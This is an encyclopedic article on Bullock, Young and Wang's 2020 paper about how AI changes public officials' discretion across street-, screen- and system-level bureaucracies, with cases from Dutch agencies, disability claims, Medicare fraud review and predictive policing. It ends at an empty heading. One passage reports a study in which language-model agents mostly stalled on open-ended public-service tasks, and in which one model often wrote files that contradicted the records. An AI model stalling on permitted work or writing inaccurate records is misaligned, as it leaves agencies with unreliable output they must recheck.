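# Bullock, Young and Wang on AI, Bureaucratic Form and Discretion in Public Service

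## The 2020 paper and the theory of bureaucracy it extends

*Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Form, and Discretion in Public Service* is a research article by Bullock, Young and Wang (2020) about what happens to the judgment of public officials when their agencies adopt artificial intelligence (AI). It belongs to public administration, the study of how governments carry out their policies. The article extends a 2002 theory by two Dutch scholars, who argued that computers were moving decisions in large public agencies from the officials who met citizens to the people who designed the software. This account is based on the article's abstract and related work.

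Justin B. Bullock and Matthew M. Young were assistant professors in 2020, Bullock at Texas A&M University's Bush School of Government and Public Service and Young at Syracuse University's Maxwell School. Earlier that year they wrote *Risk Management in the AI Era*, a guide for public managers. Yi-Fan Wang was at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, where he later completed a doctorate, according to the university's alumni page.

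Their article appeared in *Information Polity* in December 2020, in a special issue on algorithmic transparency in government. The journal's editors-in-chief, Meijer and Webster, wrote in *The unsung heroes of Information Polity* (2020) that the theme was chosen because AI and large-scale data analysis had made government decisions hard to follow, even for scholars of digital government. The guest editors, Giest and Grimmelikhuijsen (*Introduction to special issue algorithmic transparency in government*, 2020), brought together papers on every level from European regulation to the individual official.

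Bullock and colleagues asked how AI may change an agency's bureaucratic form, meaning the way it organises its decisions, and how that form may change the way the agency uses AI. They also asked how this affects discretion, the room an official has to judge how a rule or goal applies to a case. They examined health insurance auditing and policing, and found that AI's effect on discretion varies with bureaucratic form and is not always in the same direction. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025), a mainly conceptual study, argues that AI redistributes discretion among institutional levels, professional roles and citizens rather than simply adding to it or taking it away.

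### Discretion and its sources

In the Netherlands before 1990, a police officer who stopped a speeding car had the discretion to write a ticket or let the driver go with a warning, and much depended on whether the driver seemed likely to take a warning seriously. The speed limit was the same for everyone, but the officer judged how to apply it to a particular driver on a particular road. Bullock and Young connect discretion with uncertainty. Someone has to use judgment when an agency cannot specify a task completely in advance, whereas a fully specified task leaves little for the person doing it to decide.

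The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the classic explanation of why so much of this judgment falls to people at the bottom of the hierarchy. In *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969), he drew together material on American police officers, teachers and lower-court judges. He called them street-level bureaucrats, his term for public employees who deal with citizens constantly, work with a good deal of independence and can do those citizens a lot of good or harm.

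They also work with too few resources, including time and information. A police officer breaking up a bar fight may have no time to find out who started it, and so arrests both parties. Judges in big cities handle tens of thousands of cases a year and cannot form a full picture of each. The public also expects these officials to treat everyone alike and to treat each case on its own merits, which are contradictory demands. Lipsky argued that officials cope by inventing shortcuts and routines, such as setting bail without knowing the defendant's background. In his later book, *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), he concluded that such workers in effect make public policy, whatever the legislature wrote.

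*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens 2020) reduces Lipsky's explanation of discretion to scarcity and open rules. No tax authority has the staff to check every return fully, so someone must choose which to check. A rule that lets a city revoke a permit for fire safety breaches does not specify how serious a breach must be. This explanation suggests that an agency might get rid of discretion by using software to process every case at little cost, with lawmakers writing rules detailed enough for the software to follow. Dutch agencies adopted both the software and the detailed rules.

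### From the street to the screen to the system

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, described the result as a passage through three bureaucratic forms. They limited the theory to "decision-making factories", large agencies that decide thousands of individual cases under a legal framework, and left open whether it would hold for teaching, nursing or policing. Their main example was the Dutch system of student grants, which is useful because the same kind of claim went through all three forms within about forty years.

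Suppose a shopkeeper's daughter applies to the State Student Grants Department for a grant in the 1950s. The department is a street-level bureaucracy, in which frontline officials decide cases themselves. An official judges whether she is gifted enough and her family poor enough. Her father keeps no proper accounts, so the official estimates his income. The official may telephone the dean to ask about her progress. He may also award her less than he would a boy, reasoning that a girl can sew her own clothes. Bovens and Zouridis report all of these practices. They also describe a department head who saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

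Computers play no part in such a decision, except perhaps to store the file. The official has discretion, and the main check on it is a superior who has to sign. Bovens and Zouridis list further restraints that Continental European states built up over the twentieth century: legal principles such as proportionality and equal treatment, internal guidelines, legal review before a decision goes out, objection procedures and appeal to a court. Many of these arrived late. According to Zouridis and colleagues, Dutch officials had almost no detailed rules to follow in many policy areas, and there was no independent judge for administrative affairs until the end of the 1980s. Office culture, including the rule about sewing, was their main restraint.

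The department brought in its first computers in the mid-1960s to store student records and print decisions. Automating one step of a process forces an agency to standardise the steps before it. A template for decision letters requires a fixed set of possible decisions, which requires a standard method of assessment, which in turn determines the facts the agency has to collect. By the early 1980s, officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decision, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it.

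This is a screen-level bureaucracy, in which officials handle cases through a computer system that structures and limits their choices. A new Student Finance Act confirmed the change in 1986 by specifying the assessment in elaborate detail. If the shopkeeper's daughter had applied that year, a form processor would have typed in her answers, and the computer would have made the decision and printed it without anyone asking about her sewing. The checks had also moved, into the statute and the objection procedure, which was the only way her case could reach a person with authority to think about it. The employees who processed forms had discretion only in how they read and entered them.

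Bovens and Zouridis suggest that the screen-level bureaucracy, the halfway form, may be the worst of the three from a constitutional point of view. They cite Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found in 2000 that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system (software that applies rules taken from specialists or statutes) fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the system gave incomplete support, because officials relied on it too heavily.

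Around 1996 the grants agency reorganised again. Applicants began to enter their own data electronically, and the agency linked its computers to those of other public bodies so that it could get parents' income from the tax authorities and personal details from the municipality. The form processors began to disappear. In this system-level bureaucracy, software decides most cases. The staff are the people who design and maintain it, managers who oversee production, and a small number who answer questions or handle objections. A claim like the daughter's could now go from application to payment without an employee opening it.

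Discretion remains here because somebody has to turn the statute into software. They must define vague terms and decide what counts as income or as a travel expense, and their choices then apply to every applicant at once. Bovens and Zouridis therefore regard system designers, and the legal and IT staff around them, as the successors of street-level officials. At the grants agency, for example, designers built one reading of the travel expenses scheme into the algorithm for the Student Finance Act, and the administrative court rejected that reading.

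The court could do so because a case came before it. But Bovens and Zouridis argue that courts and objection procedures suit decisions about individuals, whereas a designer's work is closer to drafting rules and calls for political control. They found little such control in place. Their proposals included parliamentary supervision of government software, public access to the decision rules, and hardship clauses, which let citizens raise circumstances the program has no field for.

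The line between screen-level and system-level bureaucracy is less clear than the names suggest. Bovens and Zouridis characterise the screen-level form by partial human involvement in cases, yet after 1986 the form processors had no say in grant decisions. From 1990, no human judgment went into speeding fines either. A camera photographed the licence plate, police staff entered the data, and a central collection agency sent out the fine. Bovens and Zouridis still call that agency a supreme example of a screen-level bureaucracy. In both cases, the step to system level seems to depend less on who decides than on whether employees still handle the paperwork and how closely the agency connects its computers with those of other bodies. It therefore makes sense that Bullock and colleagues treat bureaucratic form as a continuum.

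Some agencies make this shift more easily than others. Laws with an if/then structure translate well into software, unlike laws that only list interests for an official to weigh. Size helps, and so does centralisation, because many independent offices have little reason to build one shared system. Bovens and Zouridis add that a large agency also needs a dominant group of legal experts and system designers, backed by managers who want efficiency. Once in place, the software creates pressure for more standardised rules and more centralised organisation, which make further software attractive.

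### How much the computers decide

By the mid-2010s, computers made most decisions on child benefit and income tax in the Netherlands. Zouridis and colleagues describe both operations, which van Eck had studied in 2015 and 2016. When parents register a birth, the municipality's record goes to the Social Insurance Bank, which prepares an application for child benefit and lets the parents check it. In 2014 a computer decided 77% of cases in this scheme, which had just under two million claimants. Civil servants decided the rest, either because the system had flagged possible fraud or because the case had an international aspect on which the databases held too little information. For income tax, computers decided about 90% of the 11 million returns that citizens submitted each year.

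These percentages count decisions, so they are a poor measure of lost discretion. Most child benefit claims are easy, and an official in 1960 probably needed little judgment to decide them either. Officials also still handle ten per cent of the 11 million tax returns, which is more than a million a year. The more telling change is that officials still use their judgment in hard cases but no longer choose which cases those are. Software selects them, using fraud risk rules that somebody wrote beforehand.

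There is also evidence that frontline officials keep more discretion than the 2002 theory implied. Zouridis and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Koopmans-van Berlo and de Bruijn, who found that information technology narrowed Dutch inspectors' leeway and that the inspectors behaved strategically to protect it. Jorna and Wagenaar went further in 2007, arguing that officials in system-level bureaucracies still interpret and choose, and that the technology hides this discretion without moving it elsewhere. For example, an official who knows how the program will respond can enter a description of a client's situation that produces the desired outcome. This works best where the law is complicated. Staff who assess the taxes of small and medium-sized businesses have also kept discretionary powers, though automation is advancing there too.

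If Jorna and Wagenaar are right, some discretion stays with front-line staff, where managers cannot see it, rather than moving to system designers. But research on employment services in Australia and Denmark found that after automated systems arrived, professionals felt more like administrators at a screen than street-level professionals. The hidden discretion they retain seems to be much smaller than what Lipsky described.

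Meanwhile the designers gained influence. After several expensive failures with large systems, Dutch agencies turned to small teams that improve existing software bit by bit. The agency that collects traffic fines has such a team in a separate building, where it is free to develop ideas and propose them to management. Data analysts have joined these teams, looking for patterns that show which debts are worth pursuing or which taxpayers need checking. Ministers and senior managers formally approve whatever these specialists suggest, so the legal lines of authority are unchanged, but Zouridis and colleagues say both groups have considerable discretion in practice.

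### The gap the paper set out to fill

All of this concerns fairly old-fashioned software. The Dutch child benefit and tax systems put citizens' data into formulas that people wrote. Zouridis and colleagues liken them to a Norwegian housing aid system that Jon Bing said nobody would call artificial intelligence. They say explicitly that they have not dealt with AI, except to predict that it will in turn replace the software engineers and data analysts.

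Bullock and Young explain why AI might behave differently. The systems they have in mind use machine learning, in which developers train a network of simple connected units on many examples instead of writing out the steps of a decision. Training strengthens the connections that led to a correct answer and weakens those that led to a wrong one, until the network performs reliably on its own.

Machine learning raises two difficulties for the theory of system-level bureaucracy. When designers at the grants agency misread the law on travel expenses, their reading was a definite rule that a court could examine and reject. A trained network may contain no such rule, because its designers choose the examples and the standard of correctness and leave the rest to training. It is therefore less clear that the designers hold discretion in the sense Bovens and Zouridis meant. Machine learning also does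 not need a law in if/then form, so it could be used for work that the older theory treated as awkward to automate, and in agencies that had stayed at street level for that reason.

Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019) had already argued in *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance* that AI was speeding up the shift towards system-level bureaucracy. They introduced the term "artificial discretion" for the use of AI to support or replace officials' discretion. Bullock and colleagues judged that researchers still knew too little about how AI, as a distinct kind of information technology, relates to discretion and to the full range of bureaucratic forms, from street-level to system-level. Their framework combines the theory of system-level bureaucracy with research on how AI's effects depend on the task and its organisational setting.

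## Which public tasks the authors see as open to automation

Bullock and his co-authors worked out which public tasks suit AI in three publications before the *Information Polity* article. Bullock (2018), a conference abstract in *Reforming Administration*, described a "not too distant future" in which intelligent machines might be the best choice for decisions at both street level and system level. The later publications are more cautious and sort decisions task by task.

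### Complexity, uncertainty and level

Bullock's 2019 article *Artificial Intelligence, Discretion, and Bureaucracy*, a theoretical study summarised in French in Université Laval's *L'intelligence artificielle dans l'administration publique*, gives the simplest account. Bullock sorts tasks by complexity and uncertainty, and considers those very low in both the best candidates for automation, while people should keep those very high in both. Running a library, catching drivers who go through red lights and processing student loan applications belong to the first group. Firefighters and police officers often work in the second, where technology can extend their discretion without replacing it.

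Bullock accepts that officials have biases and make mistakes, and that an automated decision might be fairer because it leaves no room for favouritism. He leaves the complex tasks to people mainly because he is cautious about machines.

Officials need discretion when a task is uncertain because the agency cannot write complete rules for it. Rules for issuing a permit are easy to write, since the clerk checks the same few things in every application. A caseworker deciding whether a child is safe at home may not know which facts matter until she has visited, and she cannot be sure how the child would fare under either decision. Bullock and Young describe such judgment as a kind of classification. The official decides what kind of case she has, such as a complete application or a child in danger, and her answer determines what the agency does next. Trained neural networks also classify things,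 so machine learning can take over or assist with some of this work.

Young and colleagues added the level at which someone does a task. At the micro level one official can act alone, at the meso level a team or several parts of an organisation are involved, and at the macro level the task concerns policy or relations between institutions. The more people a decision requires, the more each person's choices depend on everyone else's. Bullock and Young's example of a micro task is filling a pothole, which a road crew can do without anyone's consent because the rules already specify what to do. Setting up a new performance management system is a meso task because departments have to coordinate.

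Young and colleagues also specified that AI should be compared with an unaided official doing the same task, not with a standard of error-free decisions, which officials do not meet either.

### The grid and its pairing

Bullock and Young's 2020 guide for public managers combines level and discretion in a grid and pairs each degree of discretion with a use of AI, as shown in the last row below. They adapted both the grid and the pairings from Young and colleagues.

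| Level | Low discretion | Medium discretion | High discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro (individual) | Data entry; issuing licences or permits | Placing children in foster care; sentencing and parole | Emergency response |
| Meso (organisation) | Facilities operations | Hiring; performance management | Goal setting; strategic planning |
| Macro (institution) | Statutory obligations | Policy formulation | Crisis response and management |
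| **Suggested use of AI** | Automation | Decision support; predictive analytics | Generating new data; simplifying complex data; finding relationships |

Bullock and Young admit that the divisions are arbitrary cuts in a continuum. Discretion also doesn't rise steadily with rank, since executives have routine duties and frontline staff meet cases that no procedure covers. The pairing leaves out level because Bullock and Young consider the degree of discretion the best guide to how an agency should use AI. Level matters more when a manager asks how many other people a change would affect and whether they would regard it as legitimate.

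Deciding whether to grant a resident a permit to run a market stall is a micro task with low discretion, so the grid places it among the tasks suited to automation. Software compares the application with the requirements and issues the permit. Bullock and Young expect AI to outperform officials here on speed, error rate and cost per case, partly because people make mistakes when they are bored. Young and colleagues add that the savings depend on volume, since the system is expensive to design but each further decision costs little. A town that issues forty permits a year may save too little to justify the system.

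Placing a child in foster care is also a micro task, but with medium discretion. A predictive model could use thousands of earlier cases to estimate the risk to the child, and the caseworker would weigh that estimate against what she saw in the home. She would still make the decision, because her aims of protecting the child and keeping the family together conflict and because the consequences are hard to foresee. Young and colleagues cite foster care as an example of a task where officials' predictions are often inaccurate, so a good model might help her considerably.

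Bullock and Young warn that a decision support tool, meaning software that advises an official who keeps the final decision, can replace the official in practice if the agency punishes departures from the tool's advice. For example, a caseworker who leaves a child at home despite a high risk score will have to justify that decision if the child is hurt. A model trained on prejudiced past decisions will also learn the prejudice. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) considers child welfare tools built on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on huge amounts of text. It argues that agencies should require such tools to centre on human discretion, including the caseworker's expertise and value judgments.

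The official in charge of the emergency response to a flood has the most discretion of all. Information is poor, time is short and the situation changes by the hour. AI can turn video and sensor readings into usable data, or find patterns that suggest which streets will flood next, but a person decides whom to rescue first. Bullock and Young note, however, that decision support and better data reduce uncertainty, which lets an agency standardise the work and leave less to discretion. An agency that uses AI as they recommend for a high-discretion task may therefore turn it into a medium-discretion one, for which they recommend something else.

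### What AI can do and what people will accept

Bullock and Young gave a technical reason and a political reason for the pairing. As discretion increases, tasks become more complex, their goals conflict and their consequences are less certain, which made them difficult to automate with the AI of 2020. Bullock and Young also expected agencies and the public to resist giving machines the final decision, and they argued that life-or-death choices with winners and losers require a human decision maker. After a disaster, they wrote, people need a recognisable human face to hold accountable, "whether the response is adequate or not".

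Only the technical argument against automation depends on how good AI is. If a system predicted harm to children better than any caseworker, that argument would be much weaker for foster care, but parents might still insist that a person decide whether to take their child away.

The technical reason is much weaker than it was in 2020. Bullock and Young half expected this, calling the boundary between AI tools and human discretion "a moving target". Young and colleagues had also said it was unclear at what level of discretion AI would become less effective than people. In March 2024, the Alan Turing Institute's *AI for bureaucratic productivity* estimated that 84% of the UK central government's complex, repetitive transactions were highly automatable. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) wrote that AI could already match or surpass human decisions in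 many domains and seemed close to doing so in all of them. They also explained why governments might be slow to benefit. In one field evaluation, a fraud detection model identified fake firms and inspectors confirmed that they did not exist, but the tax department had no clear process for acting on the results.

The newest systems are agents, which use a language model to carry out a series of steps with little supervision. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) cites Bullock and colleagues' article in arguing that public-sector tasks suit agents because the tasks are well documented, consistently structured and frequently repeated. Low-discretion work has these qualities. Agents challenge the framework more seriously if they can also decide what needs doing when nobody has specified it.

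Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, tested this with ten language models working as agents. They built sets of files for four public-service settings, including a city's participatory budget and a hospital's ward planning, and added problems for an attentive worker to notice, such as overdue reviews and gaps in the records. They gave the agents instructions as vague as "Do what you want." The agents read the records in 96.9% of these runs, but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. When the researchers asked for a summary of the files, the agents produced something in 86% of runs, though they had read the main records in only half.

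In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent said it needed an instruction. This may sometimes have been the sensible response, but the agents had no way to ask anyone, so the test counted it as inaction.

Most of the ten models were small or old by late 2026, so their passivity is weak evidence of how the best agents would behave. A follow-up used a slightly clearer instruction, to look at the files and see what needed doing, and included a newer model. That model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked on at least one of the problems in 87% of its runs, against 3.1% for the other nine models together, but it also wrote a file that contradicted the records in 35% of its runs. It could act without a defined task, but a public agency would have had to check everything it wrote.

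Better evidence is scarce because researchers have seldom tested agents on government work. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) reviewed 1,304 papers on agent tests and found no test that met all its criteria, which included realistic public-sector tasks and measures of cost and fairness. Agencies can no longer assume that AI can't do medium-discretion tasks, but they have no good measure of how well current agents would handle parole or foster care.

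The political reason still holds, though Bullock and Young did not support it with evidence about public opinion. It cannot be an objection to every final decision by a machine, since Dutch computers were deciding most child benefit and income tax cases by the mid-2010s. It is stronger where a decision involves choosing between values. A preprint, *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, argues that citizens in a democracy have a claim to individual consideration from officials who give reasons and answer for their decisions, so it treats replacing officials as a constitutional question as well as a technical one. More capable AI might meet part of this objection by handling unusual cases better, but it would not settle who is responsible when a decision is wrong.

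Political resistance also does not neatly match the grid's columns, and the tasks that are easiest to automate may be among the hardest for a government to hand over. Bullock and Young point out that replacing low-discretion jobs is highly contentious, because people lose their work and public-sector unions are strong. Using AI to process data in an emergency, by contrast, threatens nobody's job.

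### A test case in disability claims

The most direct challenge to the framework came from Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022) in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, a chapter in a handbook that Bullock edited. They noted that Bullock, Young and their co-authors had theorised that AI has the most impact on low-discretion tasks. Glaze, Ho and colleagues offered a counterexample from the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which had brought AI into decisions on disability benefits.

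These decisions require much judgment. A claimant who appeals can have a hearing before one of about 1,500 administrative law judges. The judge works through five questions, from whether the claimant is working to whether the claimant could do any other existing job. The answers depend on medical evidence that doctors and judges may read differently, and on an estimate of what a person with, say, a bad back and depression can still do. A 1978 study found wide disparities between judges, which seemed to come from subjective factors, and Glaze and colleagues report that such disparities persist.

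The SSA's Insight software checks the written decision for about 30 kinds of quality issue. It extracts the findings and reasoning from the text, retrieves the claimant's records from the agency's databases, and then applies fixed rules and machine learning to look for contradictions and departures from policy. For example, if a decision cites a regulation that applies only to people of a certain age, Insight can check the claimant's date of birth. Staff at hearing offices use Insight on drafts so they can correct mistakes before the judge issues the decision. Analysts at the appeals level use it on decisions already issued.

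The SSA introduced Insight in stages, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019). Some appeals analysts began a pilot in January 2017, and all appeals analysts had access by August. The rollout to hearing offices began at five sites that September and finished a year later. Glaze and colleagues date full deployment slightly later, to late 2017 for appeals and late 2018 for hearings. Decision writers at the hearing offices had to run Insight on decisions fully in the claimant's favour, but appeals staff could choose whether to use it.

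The results from the appeals level look good. The agency studied about 50,000 cases from the first five months of general access. Analysts who used Insight recorded 0.9 errors per case, against 0.7 for those who did not, and took 4.7 fewer days on average. Their superiors returned 12.6% of their cases for quality problems, compared with 21.5% for non-users. But analysts chose whether to use the software, and careful or confident ones may have been more likely to use it. The agency then stopped tracking the results because updating the reports by hand took too much work.

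The auditors had even less evidence from the hearing offices. The agency had recorded too little during the rollout for them to determine whether Insight had improved drafts or reduced the number of cases sent back to judges. Some users complained of inaccurate alerts. Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that formal evaluation has been limited. Two of them had a stake in the project, Kurt Glaze as Insight's creator and Gerald Ray as a senior official in the appeals office where it began.

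Even if Insight works as well as claimed, Bullock and Young have a good reply. The software doesn't decide any part of a claim or recommend particular corrections, and it reminds staff that its alerts are only a starting point for their own analysis. The Social Security Administration (2024) lists it as "decision support software", which is the grid's recommendation for tasks with medium discretion. The grid doesn't include disability claims, but it does include sentencing and parole, which Bullock and Young class as medium. They claimed that low-discretion tasks suit complete automation, which is compatible with AI having a large effect on other tasks.

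Insight also depends on the parts of the job that the SSA has specified most fully. Its designers could build it because policy fixes the order of the five questions and standard templates follow that order in every decision. Checking a date of birth against a regulation takes little discretion, even when it is part of a judgment that takes a lot. Insight therefore fits the framework when the framework is applied to single tasks, as Young and colleagues intended. But the case also shows that a manager learns little from labelling a whole job "high discretion".

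Glaze and colleagues suggest that years of better, AI-assisted human decisions might eventually give agencies records good enough to train "a responsible decision-making AI system". Such a system would decide claims itself, so the reply that Insight only assists would not apply to it.

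## How AI affects discretion in health insurance auditing and policing

Bullock and colleagues found that AI's effect on discretion is "nonlinear and nonmonotonic as a function of bureaucratic form". This means that the effect does not change in equal steps between street-level and system-level agencies, and that it rises over part of the range and falls over another. They also found that AI "may act as an accelerant", speeding the move from street-level and screen-level to system-level bureaucracy even in organisations that had resisted that move.

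To illustrate the first finding, suppose three agencies each handle 100 cases a week and start using AI. At the street-level agency, the number of cases in which officials use their own judgment falls from 90 to 85, because they mostly ignore the software. At the screen-level agency, it falls from 50 to 20, because AI can now handle judgments that the old program left to people. At the system-level agency, it rises from 5 to 10, because AI flags unusual cases that the old program would have paid automatically and sends them to a person.

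The first finding rules out a pattern in which AI removes steadily more discretion, or adds steadily more, the closer an agency is to system level. In the example, the first two agencies fit the pattern of growing loss, but the third does not. Officials in computerised agencies may still have less discretion than others, and in the example the system-level officials have the least. The finding would also fit other patterns, including one where AI adds discretion in the middle of the range and removes it at both ends.

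The second finding is about agencies that change form. The street-level agency in the example lost only five cases to AI, but it may have to record its work in a standard format to use the software. That could make it more like a screen-level agency, where AI takes over far more cases.

Bullock and colleagues called their two cases "strongly differing". An insurance auditor applies written payment rules to claims that arrive as codes in a database. The auditor doesn't have to decide at once, and medical records will often show whether the insurer should have paid. A police officer deals with people face to face, often alone and in a hurry, and nobody can establish later whether a burglary would have happened if the patrol car had gone somewhere else. Policing mostly lacks the volume and detailed rules that helped Dutch tax and benefit agencies reach system level, while payment auditing has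 both.

### From a suspicious bill to a decision

Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for elderly and disabled people, pays more than a billion claims a year. GAO's *Medicare* (2026), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, explains how the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) looks for fraud in these claims.

Ordinary software first checks every claim against fixed rules. For example, it rejects a claim with a missing entry or one for two services that a provider may not bill together. CMS also runs the Fraud Prevention System, whose models look for unusual billing patterns and give each provider a risk score. They generally don't determine whether a particular claim is fraudulent. Some models use fixed thresholds, such as more than 24 hours of care billed in a day, and others use machine learning.

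Suppose a small equipment supplier suddenly bills Medicare for thousands of urinary catheters. The system flags the jump, and the lead goes to a contractor that investigates fraud for CMS. The contractor's investigators decide whether to open a case. If they do, they may interview patients, visit the supplier's premises and examine medical records. Clinicians who review the records must judge whether each patient needed the catheters, which a billing code can't show. The investigators can then recommend that CMS suspend the supplier's payments or expel it from Medicare. CMS officials told GAO that they have no authority to deny a claim based solely on data analytics.

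In a real case of this kind in 2023 and 2024, 15 suppliers allegedly billed more than $4 billion for catheters that patients neither needed nor received. CMS suspended payments to the suppliers and says this blocked over 99% of the money.

Counting the cases that people handle would badly understate their discretion. Reviewers generally examine the medical records for less than 1% of claims, so software alone handles nearly all claims, but a decision about one provider can affect thousands of them. CMS estimates that it prevented $11.9 billion in potentially fraudulent payments in the fiscal years 2022 to 2024. This includes about $8 billion from revoking or pausing providers' right to bill and $2.6 billion from suspending payments, compared with $27 million from reviewing claims before payment. The two largest figures are projections of what CMS would otherwise have paid, so they are less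 certain than a count of rejected claims.

The investigators also influence the software. They build their own models and can ask CMS to change those in the Fraud Prevention System, while CMS tracks which models produce useful leads. In the Dutch agencies, system designers took over discretion from frontline officials, but here some organisations both design models and investigate leads.

CMS has since become more aggressive. Its *Crushing Fraud Annual Report* lists 537 payment suspensions for 2025 and 5,586 providers and suppliers expelled. HHS's *CMS Testimony on Combatting Medicare and Medicaid Fraud* (2026) describes a new operations centre where data analysts work alongside investigators, lawyers and the police to act quickly on suspicious patterns. In May, a senior CMS official said the agency used AI "every day" to flag suspicious claims and had a "much longer leash" to pursue fraud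 under the Trump administration (FedScoop, 2026). This extra discretion came from politics rather than from AI.

Traditional Medicare has mostly paid for care without requiring approval in advance, but in 2026 it began testing AI-assisted approval before treatment for selected services under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. The test is described in the *Report to Congress* (2026) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. Private companies run the reviews, and their clinicians must review requests that the company would turn down, according to CMS's *WISeR Provider Fact Sheet*. Under CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology*, companies earn nothing for refusals later overturned on appeal.

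In Texas, about 62% of requests succeed on first submission and 84% after a physician's review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. So more than half of the requests that fail at first succeed later. Some may succeed because the provider sent better records, but the clinicians don't seem to be confirming refusals without scrutiny. They also have discretion that hardly anyone in traditional Medicare had before, because it seldom required prior authorization.

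### A test on unemployment claims

None of these official figures measures how many errors the software misses. The nearest test comes from unemployment insurance, which also has many improper payments, meaning payments that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount, whether through fraud or error. Matthew Young, Himmelreich and colleagues (2022) studied 785,159 US claims from 2002 to 2018 in *Using artificial intelligence to identify administrative errors in unemployment insurance*. Government auditors had picked the claims at random and checked each one, so the researchers knew which contained errors. About 81% had no errors, 9.6% were overpaid, 7.6% were underpaid, and the rest had errors unrelated to the amount.

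The researchers trained seven models on 80% of the claims and tested them on the rest. CatBoost, which builds a series of decision trees that each correct mistakes made by the earlier ones, performed best, beating four neural networks. When it flagged a claim as overpaid, it was right 74% of the time, but it found only 49% of the overpayments and 17% of the underpayments.

The researchers then retrained the model with a heavier penalty for missing the rarer kinds of claim. It found many more errors but also raised many more false alarms. The table applies the study's rates to 1,000 typical claims, of which 96 would be overpaid and 76 underpaid.

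| | Ordinary training | Heavier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged as overpaid | 63 | 229 |
| Of these, really overpaid | 47 | 78 |
| Claims flagged as underpaid | 19 | 162 |
| Of these, really underpaid | 13 | 38 |

An auditor who opens a flagged file will usually find a mistake under the ordinary setting. The heavier penalty makes most flags wrong, but three times as many underpaid people could get their money. Young and colleagues point out that this technical setting is a choice between public values. Whoever adjusts it has discretion over every claimant, much like the designers at the Dutch student grants agency.

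The training data may also be biased. Congress has required states to look for overpayments but has never pressed them as hard to find underpayments. Auditors may therefore have looked harder for overpayments, and a model trained on their results would learn to do the same.

Young and colleagues advised against letting such a system decide anything alone. They suggested using it instead of random selection to choose which claims auditors examine. This would take little discretion from the auditors, who don't choose the cases under random selection either. But random audits supplied the training data, so an agency that checked only flagged claims would stop learning about the errors its model misses.

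The study is good evidence that AI can help find payment errors, though the models are several years old. It is much weaker evidence about discretion because no auditor used the system. An auditor with 229 flagged files might check each one carefully or start trusting the flags to save time.

### Where a forecast sends a patrol

Predictive policing software estimates where crime is likely and marks small areas on a map. Police departments can use these forecasts in different ways, and the *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment* tested three of them. Researchers randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups. In the first group, officers heard about the predicted areas at roll call. In the second, the department dedicated a marked car to those areas, and in the third, a plain-clothes car. The fourth group patrolled as usual.

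An officer who hears about the car park at roll call can decide to patrol somewhere else, but an officer in the dedicated car has much less choice. The forecast is of the same kind in both cases, so the difference comes from the department's orders. Either officer may see a man trying car doors and have to decide, without help from the forecast, whether to watch him, talk to him or arrest him.

Pittsburgh police took the stricter approach for a year, assigning uniformed officers to predicted hot spots that changed weekly (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020, *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*). Both experiments were designed to measure the effect on crime, so they provide little evidence of how officers used their judgment.

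In *Patrolling risk*, Egbert and Leese found that police departments had almost no means of tracking their patrols and had to persuade officers that the forecasts were worth following. Their research included three years of fieldwork in Germany and Switzerland and became the book *Criminal Futures*. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) cites a study by Selten and colleagues in which officers followed AI recommendations that matched their own professional intuition. If officers follow only the advice they already agree with, the software changes few decisions.

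Officers have some reason to doubt crime-forecasting software. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* reports encouraging early results, with crime falling by 8% and 9% in two Atlanta zones that piloted the software. But a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime. Poor forecasts or officers ignoring them could explain this.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises Brayne and Christin's study of a large urban police department and a criminal court. Brayne and Christin found that professionals strongly resisted algorithmic tools. Where the tools did take hold, discretion tended to move to less visible parts of the organisation.

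### Are the police becoming a system-level bureaucracy?

Zouridis and colleagues give a confusing answer to this question. They say they make "no claims" about the police, but in the same passage they write that predictive policing is already shifting police work towards system designers and data analysts, and that algorithms determine where police capacity goes and how officers work.

Bullock, Young and Wang are probably right about planning. Somebody has to choose which crimes to forecast and how large the marked areas should be, and those choices affect which residents see more police. Their claim about how officers work is harder to reconcile with Egbert and Leese's research, because if a department has to persuade its officers to visit an area, it hasn't transferred their discretion to an analyst.

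This could change as departments get better at monitoring their officers. *Using Automated Vehicle Locator Data to Classify Discretionary Police Patrol* used more than 9.7 million GPS positions, recorded every ten seconds from patrol cars in Manchester, New Hampshire. The researchers wanted to know how much time officers had between calls, but the same records could show a supervisor whether a car went to the forecast location.

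AI can also check what officers do when they get there. Police body cameras produce far more video than supervisors can watch. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports two randomised trials of AI auditing of this footage in large US agencies, with results that were "mixed but positive". Auditing covers the encounter itself, which crime forecasts leave to the officer. An officer who knows that software will review every stop may follow procedure more closely, even if the software gives her no instructions. Auditing therefore seems more likely than better crime maps to lead to the acceleration that Bullock and colleagues described, but it is still far from having software decide most cases.

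### What two cases can establish

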